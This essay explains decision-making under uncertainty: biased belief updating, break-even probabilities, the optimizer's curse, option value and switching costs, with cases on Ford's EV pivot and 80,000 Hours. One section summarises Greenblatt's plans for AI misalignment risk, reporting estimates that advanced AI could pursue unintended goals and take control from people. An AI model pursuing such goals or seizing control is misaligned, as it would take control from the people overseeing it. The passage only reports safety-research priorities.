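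In their first experiment, Massey and Wu had 40 participants from the University of Chicago each watch a computer draw ten coloured balls. The computer started with a mostly red urn, but before any draw it might switch for good to a mostly blue one. After each ball, participants gave the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers. Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch before each draw from 2 to 20 percent. They also varied the mix of balls, so that drawing a blue ball was 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely from the mostly blue urn as from the mostly red one. Participants could see these figures throughout.

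Participants paid too little attention to how common switches were and how informative the balls were. When switches were common and the balls informative, a blue ball should have raised the typical participant's probability estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by 12. When switches were rare and the balls uninformative, it should have raised the estimate by about 6 points, but it raised it by about 2. The correct rise was about four times as large in the first setting, but the shortfall was also much larger, at 11 points compared with about 4. Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it.

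Participants in this experiment underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, so it is weak evidence that anyone moves too early. Massey and Wu's third experiment is more useful here because it asked 50 students for a decision instead of a probability. They predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. The best strategy was to start predicting blue once the blue urn was more likely than the red one. In the setting with frequent changes and clear signals, students on average made their first blue prediction only when the true probability of a change was 90 percent. With rare changes and vague signals, they did so at 11 percent. Overall, they changed their predictions 42 percent more often than they should have.

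This suggests that an organisation risks moving too early when its industry is stable and the news is ambiguous, and too late when its industry is turbulent and the news is clear. A utility company should question its enthusiasm for a new technology if it is based on a few articles, and a software company should question its caution if it wants another quarter of data after several clear signs.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) studies a simpler problem where the truth does not change. The researchers recruited 500 people online and showed them a single card from one of two equally likely decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Participants judged which deck the card came from. The researchers varied the decks so that a card's likelihood ratio ranged from barely above 1 to about 20. Most earlier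 experiments had used only fairly strong signals.

Nearly everyone changed their estimate in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. They treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two thirds as strong, with strength measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their estimate of that strength towards a middle value.

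The curve they fitted to these results shows how such errors could lead the ten-team organisation to move too many teams after weak signals and too few after a strong one. Ten independent signals with a ratio of only 1.1 should raise the probability from 10 to 22 percent, which is too low to move even a spare team. Someone who misjudged each signal as the average participant did would estimate 33 percent and start moving teams. A single signal with a ratio of 20 should raise the probability from 10 to 69 percent, which is enough to move all ten teams if ruin carries an extra loss of 100. The same person would estimate 46 percent and leave four teams where they are.

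The first calculation assumes the signals arrive one by one. In the card experiment, people reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. A manager who collects ten small pieces of news and judges them together may therefore be less likely to overreact than one who revises the forecast after each one.

### From the laboratory to organisations

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in more familiar settings. They asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win after each shot in an imagined game. Fans gave a first-quarter basket, which is weak evidence about the result, about 1.6 times the weight it deserved, and a fourth-quarter basket, which is much stronger evidence, less than two thirds of the right weight. Prices from about 260,000 real sporting events on a betting exchange also moved too much early in games and too little near the end.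 The people setting those prices had money at stake, so careless survey answers can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers could not observe the true strength of the news in these markets and had to infer it from the time left.

None of this evidence comes from organisations deciding where to put their teams. Massey and Wu's participants knew how often changes happened and how informative each ball was, while managers have to guess both. Participants also earned the same reward for either kind of correct prediction and could change their minds without penalty. In a company, the people running existing projects have a reason to doubt the evidence for change, while those who would run the new ones have a reason to believe it. Either motive could easily outweigh the effects found in the experiments.

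Estimates may also depend on how the question is put. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave participants the same information and asked them either which state they were in or what would happen next. People underreacted to the information when judging the state and overreacted when forecasting. So a committee that asks "Has the scenario begun?" may be too cautious, while a sales department forecasting next year's orders from the same news may be too bold. Asking both questions and looking into any disagreement would be sensible.

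A later model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* also implies that the pattern of weak and strong signals may not hold when people neglect several features of a situation at once. The experiments are therefore a poor basis for a fixed correction, such as always halving the weight of weak evidence.

*Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that people got better at detecting change with practice on average, but hardly at all in some of the 12 environments tested. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. An organisation that considers a pivot once a decade gets very little feedback. Massey and Wu advise spending more effort on finding out how stable the environment is and how reliable its signals are. For the ten-team organisation, this means estimating the base rate and the likelihood ratios before arguing about the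 latest news.

### Ford and the electric truck

In the early 2020s, many carmakers moved large sums from petrol cars to electric ones because they expected demand to grow quickly. Ford unveiled the F-150 Lightning, an electric version of its F-150 pickup truck, in May 2021. In December 2025, it said it would replace the fully electric truck with an extended-range hybrid, which adds a petrol engine to the electric drive. Bloomberg's *Ford to Take $19.5 Billion in Charges Tied to EV Overhaul* (2025) reported that the company was also cancelling another planned electric truck and converting a battery plant to other uses.

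Ford expected most of the $19.5 billion in charges to fall in the last quarter of 2025 and the rest in 2026 and 2027. It would pay more than $5 billion of the total in cash, according to Axios' *Ford pivoting to hybrids and dropping all-electric F-150, sees $20B in charges* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the company's losses on electric vehicles since 2023 at $13 billion. Ford renamed its Electric Vehicle Center in Tennessee the Tennessee Truck Plant and will build petrol trucks there.

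Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described the change as driven by customers. The company's statement, quoted by S&P Global, was broader, citing lower-than-expected demand, high costs and changes in regulation. These causes are connected. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Ford CEO Jim Farley said Trump would halve the EV market*, recalls that Farley had said several months earlier that ending the nearly two-decade-old federal tax credit for electric vehicles would halve the American market.

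If he was right, policy was a common cause of many of the encouraging signals. In 2021, rising electric sales, rivals' investment plans and new battery factories could all have been responses to the same subsidies and emissions rules, so they weren't necessarily three independent reasons for a carmaker to expect lasting demand. As long as the credit lasted, sales would have risen whether or not customers wanted electric trucks at full price, so the rise was weak evidence that they did. Sales of models that didn't qualify for the credit would have been a better indicator. The carmaker also needed a separate estimate of how likely the policy was to survive, because a factory can easily stay in use after the government that set the policy has left office.

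The charges do not show that Ford decided badly in 2021. A company that correctly gives a scenario a 75 percent chance will still see it fail one time in four. Suppose a careful carmaker had a 30 percent chance of such a write-down and a careless one had a 60 percent chance. The write-down would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and an observer who had thought it 50 percent likely that Ford was careless would raise that to 67 percent. To reach a firmer judgment, the observer would need to know what Ford believed in 2021, what evidence it had, and how much it thought it would lose by arriving late if demand had risen sharply. Farley's remark about the tax credit helps little, because he made it four years after the company presented the truck.

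General Motors and Stellantis also took large write-downs on electric vehicles in 2025 and 2026. All three companies sell many cars in the United States and faced the same change of policy, so their losses share a cause, as the earlier good news did, and are not three separate proofs that the move was a mistake. Toyota had divided its investment between hybrids, petrol cars and electric cars, so it had less to lose if electric demand disappointed and less to gain if it grew as fast as the others hoped. Its better position afterwards is again only weak evidence that it had judged the probabilities better.

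Electric sales meanwhile kept growing in China and much of Europe, so a carmaker that sells in several regions needs a probability for each of them, and perhaps for each type of vehicle. Ford seems to have distinguished between types, since it gave up on large electric trucks but still plans smaller, cheaper electric models. Transport Topics' *Ford to Suffer $19.5 Billion Hit Tied to EV Reduction* reports that Ford expects its electric unit to make a profit by 2029. Ford also expects hybrids, extended-range vehicles and fully electric ones to make up about half of its worldwide sales volume by 2030, up from 17 percent in 2025.

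## The break-even probability and how much to move

Once an organisation has a probability for the upside scenario, it needs to know what probability would justify moving a team. Assume for now that the move itself costs nothing. In the ten-team example, each team that moves loses 9 units in the base case and gains 28 in the upside scenario. Call the loss *L* and the gain *G*. The move breaks even when the average gain equals the average loss:

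*p* × *G* = (1 − *p*) × *L*

Solving for *p* gives

break-even probability = *L* / (*L* + *G*) = 9 / (9 + 28) = 0.24

The condition is simpler in odds. Moving a team is worthwhile when the odds of the upside scenario are better than *L* to *G*, here 9 to 28, or roughly 1 to 3. An organisation that starts at a 10 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 9, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 2.9. The large customer's request, with its ratio of 3, was just enough.

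The yield of 30 is the least certain number in this calculation. Managers know from past years what a floor team produces, but nobody has yet seen an upside team at work in the upside scenario. Changing only that number moves the break-even probability a long way:

| Yield of an upside team in the upside scenario | Gain from moving | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 14 | 12 | 0.43 |
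| 20 | 18 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 28 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 58 | 0.13 |

If the yield is 20, the required odds are 1 to 2, so one customer request no longer justifies a move, but two independent ones would.

Close to break-even, errors in the probability do little harm. Suppose half the managers put the probability of the upside scenario at 0.2 and the other half at 0.3. With a yield of 30, moving a team loses 1.6 units on average if the probability is 0.2 and gains 2.1 if it is 0.3, so neither choice can be a serious mistake. The managers would do better to discuss the yield, because at a probability of 0.3, moving a team loses 2.7 units on average if the yield is 14 and gains 11.1 if it is 60.

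### The optimizer's curse

Managers usually estimate the value of several upside projects and choose the one with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high. This happens even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high. A project usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because somebody overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect.

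In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment grows to about two standard deviations. Looking at more ideas can still help an organisation find a better one, but it makes the winning estimate less trustworthy.

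The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their own paper, give an average disappointment of 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 if they are two apart. The chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time in the first case and 92 percent in the second. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05.

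The remedy is to *shrink* each estimate towards the average of comparable projects:

corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × average of comparable projects

The weight *w* equals *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true yields of comparable projects and *e* is the standard deviation of the errors in estimating those yields.

Suppose that ambitious projects of this kind yield 10 on average when their scenario happens, and that the errors are as large as the true differences. The weight is then one half, and the estimate of 30 becomes 20. If the errors are twice as large as the true differences, the weight is one fifth and the estimate becomes 14. The break-even probability rises from 0.24 to 0.33 in the first case and to 0.43 in the second. An organisation that gives the upside scenario a probability of 0.3 would move its teams if it used the uncorrected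 estimate, but not if it used either corrected one.

Shrinking every estimate toward the same average with the same weight would leave their order unchanged. Here shrinking changes the decision because the floor yield is based on years of records and hardly needs correcting, while the upside yield is a guess and needs a larger correction.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinking removes the bias only if the starting assumption about comparable projects is right. Statisticians often use a hierarchical model to estimate the average and spread of those projects from the options themselves. Smith and Winkler took this approach, as did a parallel paper a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and five co-authors, 2026) applies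 a model of this type to experiments at Meta and reports less bias than with existing methods, even when the data depart substantially from the model's assumptions.

Meta runs many experiments, whereas an organisation may have four ideas for upside projects and no results from any of them. Such an organisation can compare earlier ambitious projects' results with their forecasts, then try several weights to see whether the decision changes. It should also correct for each doubt only once. Managers who lower the yield from 30 to 20 and then reduce the probability "to be safe" are probably counting the same doubt twice.

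### How many teams to move

The break-even probability shows whether to move one more team. How many more to move depends on whether the tenth team on a project is as useful as the first.

In the original example, each additional team adds as much as the one before, which economists call *constant returns*. Every team then has the same break-even probability, so the best number of upside teams jumps from none to ten at 0.24, except for any that the organisation keeps back to protect its floor. This all-or-nothing choice does better on average than dividing effort in proportion to the probabilities, which people often prefer because the jump seems extreme. Suppose someone has to guess a series of random digits, of which 80 percent are ones and 20 percent are zeros. Always guessing one is right 80 percent of the time, while guessing one 80 percent of the time and zero otherwise is right only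 68 percent of the time.

More often, returns diminish. The first teams take the most promising tasks and later ones take what is left. A convenient model is *logarithmic returns*, in which each doubling of the teams on a project adds the same amount of value. Let *f* be the number of floor teams and *u* the number of upside teams, and weight each project by what a team on it was worth in the original table. A floor team was worth 10 − 8*p* on average, and an upside team 1 + 29*p*. The organisation then wants to maximise

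(10 − 8*p*) × log *f* + (1 + 29*p*) × log *u*

At the best division, moving a little more effort in either direction gains nothing. This requires (10 − 8*p*)/*f* to equal (1 + 29*p*)/*u*, so the organisation should divide its teams in proportion to the two weights:

| Probability of the upside scenario | Floor weight | Upside weight | Upside share, logarithmic returns | Upside share, constant returns |
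|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.24 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 50% | any |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 72% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 27.1 | 91% | 100% |

With logarithmic returns, the organisation does best by moving teams to upside work gradually as the scenario becomes more likely. The best number of upside teams is three when the scenario is still unlikely, five at a probability of 0.24, seven at about 0.47 and nine at about 0.88. Dividing effort by probability alone would be wrong here too, because it ignores how much more an upside team produces if the scenario happens. At a probability of 0.1, it would put one team on upside work instead of three.

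A small organisation in a large field can face nearly constant returns even if returns for the whole field diminish. Suppose 1,000 teams across many organisations work on the same two projects, 800 on the floor and 200 on the upside, and the upside scenario has a probability of 0.1. The formula gives about 298 upside teams as the best number for the field. An organisation that has ten of the 1,000 teams and cares about the field's total result should move all ten to upside work, because each would add about 70 percent more there than on the floor, and moving ten teams would barely reduce that advantage. The organisation should therefore check how other teams are allocated before it copies the split that would be best for the whole field.

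The logarithmic model is unrealistic for very small commitments because it makes the first bit of effort enormously valuable. Some projects have a *minimum effective scale*, below which they produce little or no value. A fifth of a team may achieve nothing, a half-built factory makes nothing, and a trial with too few patients can't show whether a drug works.

Suppose upside work yields nothing unless at least six teams do it, and that each team yields the usual amounts from the sixth team on. At a probability of 0.4, a floor team is worth 6.8 and an upside team in a large enough project is worth 12.6:

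| Teams on floor / upside projects | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 68 |
| 7 / 3 | 47.6 |
| 5 / 5 | 34 |
| 4 / 6 | 102.8 |
| 0 / 10 | 126 |

An even split is the worst possible division, worth half as much as not moving any teams. An organisation that needs four floor teams to stay open can just reach the minimum for upside work with its other six. If the minimum were seven, it would have to forgo upside work, risk ruin or find a partner to supply the missing team.

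Managers can often tell which kind of returns they face by asking what the next team would do. If an eighth upside team would take on work that the managers rejected when they had three teams, returns are diminishing. If the first three teams would spend the year waiting for equipment that only a larger project could justify, the organisation should move more than three teams, or none. Each extra project also takes up managers' attention, which is another reason to concentrate resources on fewer projects.

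### Half-speed

A driver who suspects she has passed her hotel would do better to continue at 60 miles an hour, or to turn back at 60, than to compromise by slowing to 30 while she decides. If the hotel is ahead, she will reach it sooner at 60, and if it is behind her, she will reach it sooner by turning round. Even if she decides to check five more miles before turning, she will learn the answer in five minutes at 60 and in ten at 30.

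Organisations do the same when their people lose faith in the current work without starting anything else. If all ten teams stay on floor projects at half effort, and output falls in proportion, they produce 50 units in the base case and 10 in the upside scenario. Dividing the teams is a better way to act on uncertainty. Five committed floor teams and five committed upside teams produce more in both cases, with 55 units in the base case and 160 in the upside scenario.

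A subtler version is to adjust existing work partly towards the upside scenario. A floor team might change its project so that it yields 8 in the base case and 4 in the upside scenario, instead of 10 and 2. On average, this hybrid beats an ordinary floor team only when *p* is above 0.5, but an upside team beats both from 0.24 onwards, so this hybrid is never the best choice. A hybrid that yielded 9 and 15 would be the best choice when *p* is between about 0.07 and 0.35, so managers need to estimate a hybrid's yields before they dismiss it.

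Slowing down is sensible when speed itself does the damage. A charity that doubles its staff in a year may strain its managers and lose what made it work well. In that case, growing more slowly would be right even if nobody doubted the goal. Slowing down can also make sense when an organisation can't stop its current work but needs time to think about a question that thinking could settle. The driver might slow down to read a map if she has nowhere to pull over, but she should still decide how long to spend on it. Similarly, an organisation could set aside a month to investigate, or work at full effort until a fixed date and then reconsider.

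The case against half-speed rests on arithmetic and everyday examples, not on measurements of organisations. It also assumes that driving in either direction is harmless. If driving the wrong way could cause an accident, stopping would be better than choosing a direction quickly.

### Planning for the scenario where one matters most

An organisation may assume the scenario in which its work makes the most difference and plan only for that. This is *conditioning* on the scenario. Card players sometimes call a similar approach "playing to your outs". A player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as if it will be, because nothing she does matters otherwise. The alternative to conditioning is *weighting*, which means comparing options by their expected value across all the scenarios.

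The part of conditioning that is right also follows from weighting. If a scenario would turn out equally well or equally badly whatever the organisation did, it adds the same amount to every option and cannot affect the choice. The methods come apart when an organisation has some influence in several scenarios. Suppose the upside scenario comes in a mild form, with a probability of 0.25, and an extreme form, with a probability of 0.05. A team can do floor work, a broad upside project or a project designed for the extreme form:

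| One team's work | Base case (0.70) | Mild form (0.25) | Extreme form (0.05) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor project | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Broad upside project | 1 | 30 | 40 | 10.2 |
| Project for the extreme form | 0 | 5 | 100 | 6.25 |

An upside team makes the most difference if the scenario takes its extreme form. A team that assumes this form will therefore choose the last project, which has the lowest expected value of the three. Weighting each form by its probability favors the broad project instead, because most of what the team can expect to achieve comes from the mild form.

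Conditioning also becomes riskier with each added assumption. Managers might assume that a rival will fail, a law will pass, costs will fall and demand will double. If these events are independent and each has an even chance, the plan fits a future with a probability of about 6 percent. The managers may not notice this, because each assumption seemed reasonable when they made it.

An organisation that tracks the probabilities can also tell when to give up. If winning a card game is worth $100 and resigning early is worth $1, the player should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1 percent. If she played to her outs, she would continue however small the chance became. Weighting scenarios by probability also makes it easier to react to news. If an organisation has prepared only for a scenario with a probability of 5 percent, and a breakthrough gives it just as much influence in another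 scenario with a probability of 10 percent, the second now deserves twice as much attention as the first.

### Greenblatt's plans for AI risk

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is concerned that advanced AI systems could pursue goals their developers did not intend and take control from people. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five scenarios with different levels of political will, in which safety work has very different chances of success. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the American government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, there is almost no dedicated safety effort.

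Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives his figure for Plan D as about 45 percent. Plan A is the most attractive future, but he concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D. Weighting each plan's risk by the plan's probability helps explain why. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a probability of 0.1 and Plan D a probability of 0.5. Eliminating all the risk under Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.7 percentage points, while doing the same under Plan D would lower it by 22.5 points. These are upper limits, and a small team may achieve far less than 22.5 points under Plan D.

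Greenblatt was later credited as a co-author on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. *AI 2040* presents this version of Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with one of the co-authors, report that the team gives it a 5 to 20 percent chance. The estimated takeover risk under Plan A is now about 19 percent, while under Plan D it is still about 45 percent. In the illustration, the revision raises the ceiling on extra work under Plan A to 1.9 points, still far below Plan D's.

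*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* objects that the framework treats political will as fixed, although advocates can change it. If advocacy makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk falls by 0.38 points using the 2025 figures and 0.26 using the revised ones. If Plan D has a probability of 0.5, researchers would have to cut its 45 percent risk by about half a point to match the 0.26-point reduction. The estimates don't show whether this is easier than the advocacy. The essay's author runs a think tank that does such advocacy and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

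The objection applies to any organisation that can influence which scenario comes about. Such an organisation should count that influence as part of the value of its work, rather than treat the probabilities as fixed. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt himself says he thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because an incomplete version would still help.

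### 80,000 Hours and AGI

80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on pressing global problems. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it would focus its new effort on helping people prepare for *artificial general intelligence* (Bowerman, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* calls it plausible that AI companies will develop AGI by 2030, and also cites the size of the risks and how little others have done to reduce them.

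That reasoning can hold even if the probability of AGI by 2030 is below 50%. If moving resources to AGI work would gain four units in that scenario for each unit lost outside it, the break-even probability is 20%. The returns to additional work also matter, since a neglected problem probably still has good tasks that nobody has taken. The announcement's short summary gives no figures for the gain or the loss, so a reader who accepts that AGI is plausible could still disagree about the move.

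80,000 Hours kept its existing material online, including guides to other problems, but gave up most new work on those problems. *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical post by a reader, reports that about 80 percent of new podcasts and other content would concern AGI, and that the organisation might no longer promote the older material. An archive costs little to maintain and can keep helping readers for some time, so the old work kept part of its value. But the guides will go out of date, and people who would have found them through promotion may never see them.

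Other readers worried about losses that a count of articles would miss. 80,000 Hours had introduced many people to *effective altruism*, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good, and a narrower focus might bring in fewer. 80,000 Hours could also lose credibility for years if progress in AI stalled. Both losses belong in the base-case loss in the break-even formula. If they doubled it from one unit to two, the break-even probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. One commenter on the announcement, untanglerfish, accepted the new focus but wanted 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader work if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level.

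## Costly switches, waiting and pilots

So far, switching projects had no cost. In practice, a team loses output while its members retrain, close down their old work and start slowly on the new. Let this switching cost be 6 units per team, incurred once, in the year of the move. The benefit can last much longer, so the calculation also needs a horizon, here three years. The same scenario holds in all three years, and a unit is worth the same in each.

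In the upside scenario, a team that moves gains 28 units a year for three years and costs 6, a net gain of 78. In the base case it loses 9 units a year and again costs 6, a net loss of 33. If the organisation has to move the team now or never, the break-even probability is

33 / (33 + 78) = 0.30

instead of the 0.24 that applied when moving was free. The horizon matters because it spreads the cost over more or fewer years. With a one-year horizon the break-even probability is 15/37, or 0.41, and with a ten-year horizon it is 0.26.

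After the large customer's request, moving was barely worthwhile without a switching cost, gaining an average of a quarter of a unit a year. At that rate, a team would take 24 years to recover a switching cost of 6 units.

Moving teams also makes it harder to meet the floor that year, because each team that leaves lowers the base-case total by 15 units instead of 9. If four teams move at once, the organisation still produces 40 units, exactly what it needs to stay open. If all six spare teams move, it produces 10 and needs a reserve of 30 units to survive the year. The calculations below assume that it has this reserve.

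### Waiting for news

Sometimes the organisation will learn which scenario it is in whether or not it moves the team, for example because a parliament is due to vote on a law. Suppose the vote is a year away and the move can't be reversed. The organisation can then wait a year and move the team only if the news is good.

If the upside scenario turns out to be real, a team that waited gains 28 units in each of the two remaining years and costs 6, a net gain of 50. In the base case it never moves, so it gains and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 50*p* on average. Moving now is worth 78*p* − 33(1 − *p*), or 111*p* − 33. It beats waiting when

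111*p* − 33 > 50*p*

61*p* > 33

*p* > 0.54

At a probability of 0.4, moving now is worth 11.4 units and waiting is worth 20. The difference of 8.6 is the *option value*, the gain from keeping the choice open until more is known. Managers who compared moving now only with never moving would see a gain of 11.4 and go ahead, even though waiting is worth more.

The threshold is so high because moving early gains only one extra year of upside work, worth 28, but risks the whole loss of 33. With these two numbers, the break-even formula gives the same threshold: 33 / (33 + 28) = 0.54.

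Waiting has this value only if the organisation learns something in the meantime. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, a post Ben Garfinkel co-wrote about the effective altruism movement's strategy, likewise argues that somebody who can never find out which strategy is better gains nothing from being able to change it later. In the example, a team that waits a year and learns nothing has only lost a year, so if moving is worthwhile at all, it is better to move at once.

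Most news falls between these extremes. Suppose the year brings only one signal, like the customer's request, which has a 60 percent chance of arriving in the upside scenario and a 20 percent chance in the base case. At a starting probability of 0.4, the chance that the request arrives is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. If it arrives, the probability of the upside scenario rises to 0.67, and moving the team for the remaining two years is worth 25.3 units. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.25 and the team stays. Waiting is worth 0.36 × 25.3 = 9.1 units, less than the 11.4 from moving now. With this signal, the threshold for moving now is 0.37 instead of 0.54. A manager who wants to wait for more data should be able to say which data, when they will arrive and how much they could change the estimate.

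### Returning, and starting late

Few moves are completely final. If the team can go back to floor work for another 6 units, moving now is less risky. In the base case the team loses 9 units in the first year, pays 6 for the move and another 6 for the return, and so loses 21 instead of 33. Returning is worthwhile because staying would cost 18 more over the last two years. Moving now is worth 78*p* − 21(1 − *p*), or 99*p* − 21, and it beats waiting when

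99*p* − 21 > 50*p*

49*p* > 21

*p* > 0.43

Garfinkel's post defines the *reversibility* of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. Halving the return cost to 3 would double the move's reversibility by that measure and lower the threshold to 0.39.

Waiting can also cost more than the lost year. Customers may sign with a competitor, or the best sites may go to someone else. Suppose that a team that starts a year late yields only 15 units a year in the upside scenario instead of 30. It then gains 13 a year over a floor team, or 26 in two years, and after the switching cost it gains 20. Waiting is worth 20*p*. If the move is final, moving now beats waiting when

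111*p* − 33 > 20*p*

91*p* > 33

*p* > 0.36

The table gives the loss and the gain from moving now, compared with the alternative of waiting or, in the first row, never moving:

| Situation | Loss in the base case | Gain in the upside scenario | Move now above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or never | 33 | 78 | 0.30 |
| Truth in a year, move final | 33 | 28 | 0.54 |
| Truth in a year, return possible | 21 | 28 | 0.43 |
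| Truth in a year, move final, late start yields 15 | 33 | 58 | 0.36 |
| Truth in a year, return possible, late start yields 15 | 21 | 58 | 0.27 |

The threshold in the last row is even lower than the one for a now-or-never move. An organisation that can reverse the move cheaply but can't get good terms if it starts late should move early, on evidence that would not justify a permanent commitment.

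A deadline makes the choice harder when the move needs preparation. *On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone before her money runs out. She can work on her first idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or prepare a pivot, for example by researching what customers want. Preparation produces results at a known rate, but she then needs time to turn them into a working business, so they are worth less as the deadline approaches.

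If she starts out optimistic and has plenty of time, her best plan is to begin with the first idea, which could succeed quickly and save her further effort. If it doesn't succeed quickly, she prepares a pivot. If the preparation produces nothing in time, she goes back to the first idea, because a quick success there is now her only realistic hope. Without a deadline, she would never go back. If she didn't mind the effort, she would prepare the pivot first, while there was still time to use the results.

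Carnehl and Schneider's model may explain what the startup literature calls *false starts*, in which founders launch a product before doing research that might have improved it. They mention Sunil Nagaraj, who regretted rushing to launch the Wings platform for his venture Triangulate instead of checking whether customers needed it. An early start can be the founder's best choice because it saves time and money, but it lowers the overall chance of success. Greater confidence in the first idea can lower that chance further by delaying the research. An investor may be able to correct this by setting a shorter deadline, which leaves the founder too little time to put off preparation. These are results from a model, and the Triangulate story only illustrates them.

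### When neither moving nor returning pays

A switching cost opens a gap between the probability at which a floor team should move and the one at which an upside team should return. The gap is easiest to see with a one-year horizon and no option value. A floor team gains 37*p* − 9 units on average by moving, which has to exceed the cost of 6:

37*p* − 9 > 6, so *p* > 15/37 = 0.41

An upside team gains 9 − 37*p* by returning, which also has to exceed 6:

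9 − 37*p* > 6, so *p* < 3/37 = 0.08

Between 0.08 and 0.41, every team should stay where it is. If switching were free, both thresholds would be 0.24. If switching cost 9 units or more, an upside team would never return within a one-year horizon, even if the organisation knew for certain that it was in the base case.

Two organisations with the same evidence and the same yields can therefore be right to do different work. At a probability of 0.25, one that has always done floor work should continue, and one that moved its teams to upside work when the probability was higher should keep them there. An outsider can't tell from their projects that they agree about the future. An organisation that keeps its teams on upside work after disappointing news isn't necessarily doing so because of what it has already spent.

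Over three years the cost matters less, but the value of waiting widens the gap again:

| Situation | Upside team returns below | Floor team moves above |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Three years, now or never | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Three years, truth in a year, second switch possible | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Three years, truth in a year, switch final | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The lower thresholds in the last two rows come from the same reasoning as the upper ones. An upside team that returns now instead of in a year gains one year of floor work in the base case, worth 9 units. In the upside scenario, if the return is permanent, the team loses three years at 28 units each plus the switching cost of 6, or 90 in all, so the threshold is 9 / (9 + 90), or 0.09. If the team can move again after the news, it loses one year at 28 plus two switching costs, or 40, and the threshold rises to 9 / (9 + 40),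 or 0.18.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) analysed this gap for a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product fluctuates at random. Suppose that making one unit costs €10 and that interest on the cost of entering adds €1 per unit. If the price never changed, the firm should enter at any price above €11. Because the price does change, the firm waits for a higher one. Once in the market, it stays even when the price falls somewhat below €10, because if it left, it would have to pay to enter again if the price recovered. Dixit calls this *hysteresis*, meaning that what the firm does depends on its past as well as on the current price. In his numerical examples, the effect was significant even when entry and exit cost little.

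In a later article, *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit compared the theory with how firms seem to behave. They delay investment until prices are well above long-run average cost, and they stay in business through long periods of losses. His theory shows that this can be sensible, but a firm that stays through losses may instead just have a stubborn manager.

Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel had earlier studied the decision to enter, without a later exit, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In their model a project's value rises and falls like a share price, and a firm can invest in it once, at a fixed cost that it can't recover. The firm should wait until the value reaches

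cost × *β* / (*β* − 1)

where *β* is a number above 1 that becomes smaller as the value fluctuates more. In the special case where the interest rate *r* equals the rate of income lost by waiting, *β* is ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/*σ*²), and *σ* is the yearly standard deviation of changes in the project's value. With *r* at 4 percent and *σ* at 20 percent, *β* is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

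In McDonald and Siegel's model, the firm always knows the project's current value but not its future value. For the organisation with ten teams, the scenario is already fixed, but the organisation doesn't yet know which one it is in. The two problems need different calculations, but in both, a move that would gain something on average can still be premature, because waiting for news might prevent a loss.

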